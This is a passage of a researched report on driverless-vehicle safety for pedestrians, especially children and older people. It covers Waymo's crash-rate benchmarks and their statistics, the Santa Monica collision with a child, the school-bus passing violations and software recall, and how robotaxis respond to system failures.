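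The research therefore gives good reason to expect a detector to be worse at finding children unless its developers correct for this. We cannot infer from it how likely a Waymo car is to miss a child, or whether Waymo has made that correction. Companies could answer much of this by publishing their miss rates by age. Waymo's public research data are no substitute because they do not label children separately. Ma and colleagues also caution that a vehicle's safety depends on tracking, prediction and planning as well as detection.

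In 2023, The Intercept obtained internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, a Cruise car on a test drive recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph. Futurism reports that while Cruise was trying to improve its cars' behaviour around children, the cars became worse at identifying them.

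Cruise replied that its cars had never hit a child on the road. In Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023), a spokesman estimated the risk at one possible collision with a child every 300 million miles and said the company had since improved on that. Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a small fraction of that distance, so the absence of such collisions could not confirm the estimate.

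### Predicting what a person will do

Once the software has detected someone, it links the detections from one moment to the next to estimate where the person is heading. The simplest method is to assume the person will keep the same speed and direction. More advanced systems are trained on recorded traffic and predict several possible paths, each with a probability.

Any such method has difficulty predicting when a child will suddenly run. If a child is standing two metres from the car's path, the simplest forecast is that they will stay there. But a child who breaks into a run at 3 metres per second reaches the path in two thirds of a second. Software that processes ten images a second and needs three to confirm the movement uses almost half that time, so a cautious system has to slow down while the child is still standing.

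A slow crossing should be easier to predict, because the software can measure the person's speed. A system that assumed the walking speed built into British crossing signals would expect the average older woman to clear a 3.5-metre-wide lane about 1.5 seconds sooner than she actually would, but it would correct the error after tracking her for a few moments. Someone who hesitates, stops halfway or turns back is harder to predict.

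*VLM-VPI* (2026), which proposes a new prediction method, argues that existing systems apply the same logic to everyone, even though children are less predictable and older people take longer to decide and move. That may be true of published research systems, but commercial companies disclose too little to show whether it is true of theirs. Cruise, at least, acknowledged in documents quoted by Newsio that its cars may "need the ability to distinguish children from adults" so that they could take extra care.

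Adjusting for age is also risky because research detectors often confuse children with adults. If the software predicts that adults will wait at the kerb, it will be less cautious around a child mislabelled as an adult than it would be under a single rule for everyone. Labels can also change from moment to moment and disrupt the forecast, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It would be safer to use the age label only to add caution, and to treat anyone of uncertain age as a possible child. This would cause more unnecessary braking, which *VLM-VPI* already counts as a fault of current systems.

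### When there is no driver to look at

Pedestrians often look at a driver's face to check that the driver has seen them, and parents teach children to do the same. They can't do this with a driverless vehicle. A car with a monitoring driver can be even more misleading, because the person at the wheel may make eye contact with a pedestrian while the software is driving.

It is hard to say how much this reduces safety. Glare or darkness often hides a driver's face anyway, and a driver who seems to be looking at a pedestrian may not have noticed them. The loss probably matters most at low speed, where people negotiate who goes first. An older man who needs extra time might wait for a nod before stepping out. If he decides to let the car pass instead, it may brake and wait for him, because, according to *VLM-VPI*, current systems cannot recognise that a pedestrian means to yield until some movement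 shows it.

A display on the outside of the car could signal that it is giving way, but a young child may not understand the symbol, and an older person with poor eyesight may not see it clearly. Slowing down early and visibly is a plainer signal, though a child who has trouble judging the speed of approaching cars may misread that too.

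## How often do self-driving vehicles injure pedestrians, compared with human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars injure pedestrians far less often than human drivers do on similar streets. Waymo reports that its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 93. Waymo's rate is one such crash every 39 million miles, compared with an estimated one every 3 million for human drivers, a reduction of 93%.

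This record partly makes up for what outsiders cannot learn about the software. A car that injures few pedestrians must, on the whole, be detecting them, predicting their movements and braking well enough, or driving slowly enough that its mistakes do little harm. But the total does not show whether children and older people benefit as much as everyone else, and it provides little evidence about deaths.

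### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

No group of human drivers covered exactly the same miles as Waymo's cars, so Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have injured pedestrians over those miles. It uses police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. Few people walk on freeways, so including those miles would make human drivers look safer for pedestrians than they are on city streets.

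Waymo then corrects for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means that police records contain only 68% of them:

estimated injury crashes = police-reported injury crashes / 0.68

The benchmark therefore includes 147 crashes for every 100 in the police files. This correction adds about 30 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes. Without it, the benchmark would be 63 and the reduction 89%. The 32% is a national figure for all types of injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

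The benchmark also takes account of where in each city the cars drive:

expected crashes = sum over all areas of (Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have 0.6 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 0.2. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with 0.45, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way.

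Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the human benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal rule that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The pedestrian total includes minor injuries and crashes that someone else caused.

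### Could the difference be chance?

Seven is a small number, and the same fleet driving the same distance again might have four such crashes, or eleven. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which for seven events gives an exact 95% range of 2.8 to 14.4 for the underlying average. If the true average were 2.8, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seven or more crashes, and if it were 14.4, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer.

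Compared with the benchmark of 93, these limits give a reduction of roughly 85% to 97%. This range assumes the benchmark is exact, which it isn't. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for chance to reasonably explain the gap, and 13 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

The reduction has also been stable, at 92% in Waymo's figures through December 2025 and 93% in those through March 2026, which Waymo (2026) published in June. But each release includes all the earlier miles, so the percentage would change slowly even if the cars had recently become worse.

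The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers. It covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were each significantly less frequent than the human benchmark, and no crash type was significantly more frequent. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

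### An outside comparison

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the companies' reports instead of scaling up the human figures. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then compared the crashes that passed this test with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

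Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused an injury. The study is much less informative about pedestrians, because only one of Waymo's pedestrian crashes met its criteria.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Waymo's pedestrian crashes | 7 that caused any injury | 1 that a person would probably or possibly report |
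| Human rate per million miles | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Difference in Waymo's rate | 93% lower | 76% lower |
| 95% range | 85% to 97% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |

The two human rates differ by a factor of four. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably due to location, because the IIHS team averaged over whole urban areas, including quiet suburbs. Its San Francisco figures, for example, include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city itself.

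Waymo's record is still clearly better than that of human drivers, though by a considerably smaller margin, when the lower human rate is applied to its full 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over that distance, compared with Waymo's seven, which is a reduction of 69% (range roughly 37% to 88%). This almost certainly understates the benefit, because it compares Waymo's cars on busy streets with human drivers on all streets, and because Waymo's seven crashes may include injuries too minor for anyone to call the police. Of the 39 pedestrian crashes that Teoh and colleagues found across all companies, only six were serious enough that a person might have reported them.

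The evidence on cyclists is less consistent. In the IIHS sample, Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists. That is a rate per mile 19% higher than for human drivers, but the estimate ranges from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's longer record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The two results do not contradict each other, since the first is based on so few crashes.

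### Is the comparison fair?

The most obvious objection is that Waymo's own researchers designed the method and the company supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. However, Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation, and NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look incomplete. The IIHS study addresses much of the concern about the method, but it also had to rely on Waymo's mileage. In a comment published by Waymo, Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

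Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a subtler problem with relying on companies' reports. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on the written crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model's classification matched in only seven. A company's wording could influence human readers too, including the IIHS team. This problem affects Waymo's pedestrian count less, because the count mainly uses the separate field for injury severity and does not depend on who was at fault.

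Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than they are is not good enough. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare the cars either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. The average is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would show how much room for improvement remains, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

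A rough calculation suggests that the choice would not reverse the result. If half of the 93 expected crashes involved bad driving of this kind, removing them but keeping all the miles would leave about 46, still more than six times Waymo's total.

Newer human-driven cars might also be a fairer comparison, because many can brake automatically for a pedestrian. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results as 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. These figures imply that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, which is far too small a difference to account for Waymo's advantage. The claims covered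 injuries of all kinds, though, so they do not show how well newer cars protect pedestrians.

Professional drivers would be a more natural comparison for a taxi service, but public data on them are scarce. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. They found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. They had only about a million miles of data on Waymo's driverless cars, far too few to draw any conclusions about pedestrian injuries.

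Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked. If a pedestrian breaks a wrist jumping back from a Waymo car, or a cyclist swerves around one and hits a van, the injury isn't counted. Waymo says that police records don't list vehicles that made no contact either, so counting such cases on one side only would be unfair. Leaving them out makes the comparison more even, but neither side's total then covers all the injuries that drivers cause. The crash figures also exclude other dangerous behaviour, such as blocking emergency vehicles or, as Streetsblog points out, passing stopped school buses.

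Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to injure, which makes their crashes look milder in some published figures. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Empty cars do not lower the pedestrian injury figures in this way, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian just as badly as a full one.

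Empty trips add traffic, and every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. But at the rates Waymo reports, its cars would have to drive about 13 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced to injure as many pedestrians. Even with the lower IIHS benchmark, they would have to drive more than three miles.

Waymo's comparison covers only places where it has driven a lot: Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. None of these places gets much snow, so the figures cannot show how the cars perform in a snowy winter, whichever benchmark is used.

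### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

Teoh and colleagues counted 53 crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, of which ten were serious enough that a person might have reported them. For Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, they counted 141 crashes, 50 of them this serious. Cruise's driverless cars had two of these more serious crashes with pedestrians, and Waymo's had one. We cannot tell from these counts whether Cruise was twice as dangerous as Waymo or several times more so, because the number of miles driven is missing.

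Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. The study could therefore include every company that files reports, but a smaller share of one type of crash does not necessarily mean a lower rate per mile. The reports are also inconsistent. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

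Tesla publishes figures for supervised Full Self-Driving, but these reflect the driver and the system together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites Tesla's figure of about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, against about 0.23 million for the average driver. It notes that the average driver's car may be old and have no safety technology, and suggests that Teslas driven manually with their safety features on might be a fairer comparison. Even a fair comparison would not show how safely Tesla's robotaxis drive with nobody on board.

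None of these studies covers the services that Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide run in China. Waymo's results should not be used as evidence of those services' safety, or any other company's, because the sensors, software, streets and speeds differ. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common standard for safety claims to inconsistent reporting. Teoh and colleagues recommend a federal requirement to publish monthly mileage by city, which would fix much of this inconsistency for companies operating in the United States.

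### Why the record says little about deaths

Pedestrian deaths are so rare per mile that Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would kill about 0.6 pedestrians over the distance Waymo has driven.

| Pedestrians | US deaths, 2024 | Deaths expected over 271.3 million miles | Miles without a death needed to show a lower rate |
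|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 7,080 | 0.6 | 1.4 billion |
| 65 and over | 1,535 | 0.13 | 6 billion |
| Under 15 | 172 | 0.015 | 56 billion |

When the expected number of deaths is m, the chance of no deaths is e^(−m). With m at 0.6, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 55% chance of killing no pedestrians. The last column shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before that chance fell to 5%, which happens when m reaches 3.

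The national rate is probably too low for Waymo's streets, because it includes freeways and rural roads with few pedestrians. The IIHS data give a rough idea of how much higher the rate on those streets could be. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Those crashes include ones that killed people in cars and on motorcycles. If pedestrians died in a third of them, human drivers would have had about two fatal pedestrian crashes over Waymo's distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 14% chance of having none.

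For this reason, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes in that combined category, against 58 expected. This is encouraging, because measures that prevent serious injuries, such as braking early and keeping to the speed limit, also prevent deaths. But the category covers everyone on the road, including people in cars. A fleet could also avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

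Waymo has also tested its software on simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests show that the software can avoid mistakes that people make, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because the original crashes did not include any.

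Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic for its article *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how its record on deaths turns out. At the 4 million miles a week it was driving in June 2026, Waymo would reach a billion in about three and a half years, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned. Reaching the 56 billion miles needed to judge its record on child deaths would take more than 250 years at the same pace.

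A single death can also be hard to interpret. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include a death like this if the Waymo car made contact with the pedestrian. Because so few deaths are expected, one such case could greatly change the apparent rate.

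### Could a good average hide a worse result for children?

Waymo, Kusano and colleagues, the IIHS team and Jang all treat pedestrians as one group, without breaking their results down by age. The federal reports make such a breakdown difficult. The report on the Santa Monica collision, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, refers to the nine-year-old only as "a pedestrian".

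The average could easily hide a difference between children and other pedestrians. NHTSA's national figures imply that children under 15 make up roughly 7% of the pedestrians whom drivers injure or kill. If the same share applies on Waymo's streets, human drivers would have injured about seven children in the 93 expected crashes. Waymo's total for pedestrians of all ages is also seven. In the most extreme case, if all seven were children, the overall reduction would still be 93%, but children would have been injured about as often as with human drivers.

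That extreme is unlikely, but a smaller gap between children and everyone else would not be surprising, because research detectors miss children more often than adults. If three of the seven were children, for example, the reduction would be about 57% for children and 95% for everyone else.

By the same arithmetic, even if all seven injured pedestrians were children, Waymo's cars would have injured children at about the same rate as human drivers. Human drivers would have injured about 13 people aged 65 and over, who make up about 14% of pedestrian casualties, so Waymo's cars would have injured fewer even if all seven pedestrians were that old. These upper limits are rough because they rely on a national age mix and very few crashes.

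Waymo could show how many of the seven people were children or older adults by publishing their approximate ages. An age field in the federal reports would provide this information for every company. Seven crashes would still be too few to measure each group's risk precisely, so for now much of the evidence about children has to come from individual collisions and near misses.

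## What has happened around children and schools?

In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, so far with no reported collision. The dispute is over whether the software drove carefully enough where children were likely to be. Nobody has reported a broken sensor or failed brakes in any of these incidents.

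### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. According to the NTSB, it turned left onto 24th Street with nobody aboard and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance.

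NHTSA first reported, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable because its investigators had video from the car and a school camera.

The girl came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

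The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the slower zone. Gentle acceleration after the boundary could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph, so it may have stayed within both limits.

### How much did the quick reaction help?

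Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

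That comparison depends on the model's assumptions, and Waymo's statement does not name the model or give the reaction time, braking force or starting speed it used. "Fully attentive" presumably means the driver was watching the road when the girl appeared, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. "The same situation" presumably means the driver was also travelling at 17 mph.

If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping-distance examples, the two impact speeds imply that the driver starts braking 0.3 seconds later. The car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the driver takes 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The driver therefore starts braking 2.3 metres further on, a distance covered in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If the model assumes that people brake less hard than the car, the difference in reaction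 time is smaller.

A third of a second matters a good deal here because impact energy rises with the square of speed. A car travelling at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

### Would a slower car have stopped in time?

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school during drop-off hours, with children nearby. A quick reaction would not show that it did, because the car has to be cautious before the child appears.

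At 15 mph, a car that began braking at the same point and with the same force would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the girl. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, that reduction was at least 17² − 6², or 253, with speeds in mph. Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of 15², or 225.

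The table applies this to three starting speeds and to the two points at which braking might have begun.

| Starting speed | Impact speed if braking began where the Waymo car braked | Impact speed if braking began where the modelled human braked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph | 23 mph |

The table understates the benefit of driving slowly, because a slower car also covers less distance during the reaction time. For example, with a one-second reaction time and a starting speed of 15 mph, the modelled human would have hit the girl at about 8 mph rather than 11 mph.

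The car was already driving well below the speed limit, which probably spared the girl a much worse injury. But if it had been driving 2 mph slower, the computer's quick reaction would have prevented the collision. Waymo's comparison cannot show the effect of a lower speed if its model gives the human driver the same starting speed as the car. A careful person who saw children and a line of cars outside a school might have slowed to 15 mph or less, though a parent running late might have been driving at 25.

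There were unusually clear reasons to slow down on this street, even though the right speed is easier to choose in hindsight and drivers can't reasonably crawl past every parked car. It was a school morning, and the car had just dropped someone off outside the school.

The NTSB released its preliminary account in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the agency's final report on the school-bus cases to take 12 to 24 months. If the Santa Monica investigation takes about as long, its findings would come in 2027 or early 2028.

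### Passing stopped school buses

Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus stopped on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm. A bus can hide a child crossing in front of it, a danger much like the one in Santa Monica.

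On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

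Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an August 2025 software release. Waymo's software already included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo says the sensors and the software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed.

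This fault also shows a limit of Waymo's crash record. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, points out that Waymo's cars had driven most of their first 100 million miles on different software. A record from earlier versions cannot rule out a fault in the next update, and an update can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks. A correction can spread just as fast, and Waymo installed its fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

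### The Austin violations and the recall

Austin's record is unusually complete because the school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. The district's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

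Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

In early December, Waymo refused to suspend service but announced a voluntary recall, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by the time it filed the recall on 10 December, so no car had to go to a workshop. The filing lists 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

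The violations continued on 19 December, when, according to Blad, a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another car that stopped for a bus on 12 January but then drove past its extended stop arms after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine.

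The fault Waymo described does not explain all of these incidents, since a wrong answer from a remote assistant is a different problem. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly slow or stop, while the recall covers cars that slowed or stopped and then set off too soon. Atlanta's count also starts in May 2025, so any violations there before the August release must have had another cause.

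### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's recall fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. NHTSA will also examine what caused those later incidents.

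Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had greatly reduced the risk. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and Waymo's fleet grew in that time. Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district reported about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and four in the next nine weeks. If three of those nine weeks were school holidays, the later rate was about 0.7 per school week.

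But NHTSA's statement suggests that many more incidents occurred than Austin had reported by January. At least 14 of the Austin violations happened before the rollout began. If NHTSA counted them all, at least 15 incidents must have happened after the fix to make up a majority. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot check this or calculate a rate.

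Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

About five months of school without a citation would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras. It would be weaker evidence in other cities, where a car might pass a bus unrecorded. The Los Angeles school district, for example, told Blad that it had no documented incidents, but some may have gone unrecorded.

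### Are human drivers any better around school buses?

In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman's rough calculation suggests the opposite. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with more than 7,000 issued to human drivers, or roughly one per 100 drivers.

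This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much farther than a private car. NHTSA's mileage figure implies that each Waymo car drove about 650 to 1,000 miles a week, depending on the size of the fleet, compared with a little over 200 for a typical private car. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from about tenfold to two- or threefold.

A national estimate gives the opposite result. Blad cites a survey-based figure of 42 million illegal passes a year by American drivers, or about 13 per million miles driven. Waymo's first 19 violations in Austin work out to roughly 7 to 11 per million miles, if its cars there drove as much as its cars elsewhere.

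The Austin comparison is probably the better of the two, because the same cameras recorded both groups. Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer, which would require knowing how often each group comes upon a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had done so.

Koopman argues that the average human driver is the wrong standard here. He writes that a robotaxi should drive at least as safely in any specific situation as a careful and competent person would. This seems reasonable for school buses, since the rule is simple and a driver loses little by waiting. Human drivers also seem to learn from being caught. Koopman quotes an Austin police official who said that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

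Waymo's main defence was that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That is a good argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but it does not excuse passing a stopped bus. Waymo could have kept most of its service running while it worked on the problem. Koopman suggests avoiding bus stops when buses are due or putting safety drivers in cars that operate near buses.

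The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Austin and Atlanta had documented 32 violations by late January. Zero collisions in 32 independent incidents would be compatible with a risk as high as 9% in each. The true risk is probably far lower. If the national estimate is roughly right, human drivers pass buses illegally tens of millions of times a year, yet 172 pedestrians under 15 died in all American traffic crashes in 2024. At a risk that low, even a careless driver would usually pass 32 buses illegally without hitting a child.

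### A fall in front of a car

On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, reports his account and Waymo's. Fisher says that a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection as she stumbled, and that he rushed forward and put her stroller between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet (four metres) away. Waymo says that the car had detected the pedestrians and was already stationary when Fisher stepped in.

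Both accounts agree that the car stopped short of the girl, but they differ on whether Fisher's action had any effect. Time-stamped video from the car could settle the order of events. Even if Waymo is right, the incident is weak evidence that its cars can detect a small child lying in the road, because the software may have stopped the car for the father.

Fisher saw the car's signal that it would yield, but he did not wait to see whether it did. From where he stood, he may not have been able to tell whether the car was about to stop. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people nearby.

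None of these incidents involved an older pedestrian, but that is little evidence of how safe older people are. Austin's schools had cameras on their buses and lawyers to press their complaints. An older man who is still on a crossing when a car moves off has neither, so his near miss would probably become public only if he or a witness reported it.

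## What happens when the computer fails?

The outcome depends mainly on whether the vehicle detects the failure. Driverless vehicles carry backup computers, brakes and power supplies that can bring them to a stop when a part breaks. This equipment helps much less when every part works but the software makes a wrong decision, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses.

### Does the vehicle detect the failure?

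Sometimes a vehicle detects a fault in its own equipment. In February 2024, a Zoox test car was turning right on a green light in San Francisco when it detected a system fault. According to the crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the car braked to reach a minimal risk condition, the safety operator switched the system off, and a car turning behind ran into it. The report lists no injuries.

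In other cases the equipment works, but the system detects a situation it may not be able to handle. Waymo's cars, for example, can detect a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could make the cars slow down for such a lane on faster roads without stopping.

The hardest failures to guard against are those the system does not detect. Zoox issued a recall in May 2025 because a stopped or barely moving car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying beside it and then drive off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A toddler who has tripped or an older person who has fallen could be in that position.

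| Type of failure | Example | What can trigger a safe response? |
|---|---|---|
| Detected fault | A sensor stops sending data | The vehicle's fault monitors |
| Recognised limit | Water covers the lane | The driving software |
| Undetected error | The software loses track of someone beside the car | A separate safety system, or a person |

The type of failure can change during a trip. For example, mud on a camera may cause errors that go unnoticed until a monitor detects the poor image and the car treats it as a fault.

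### From a fault to a stop

The response to a fault begins with monitoring. Waymo (2017) said its cars could run thousands of checks a second to diagnose problems. Typical checks look for missing data, an abnormal voltage or a processor that has stopped responding. Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, monitors both whole subsystems and single components. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) explains that a fault triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle automatically brings itself to its minimal risk condition.

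If the main computer fails, another computer has to take over. Waymo runs a second one in the background throughout the trip, with the narrower job of bringing the car to a safe stop. It has to be running already because a car at 25 mph would travel 22 metres without control if the backup took two seconds to start.

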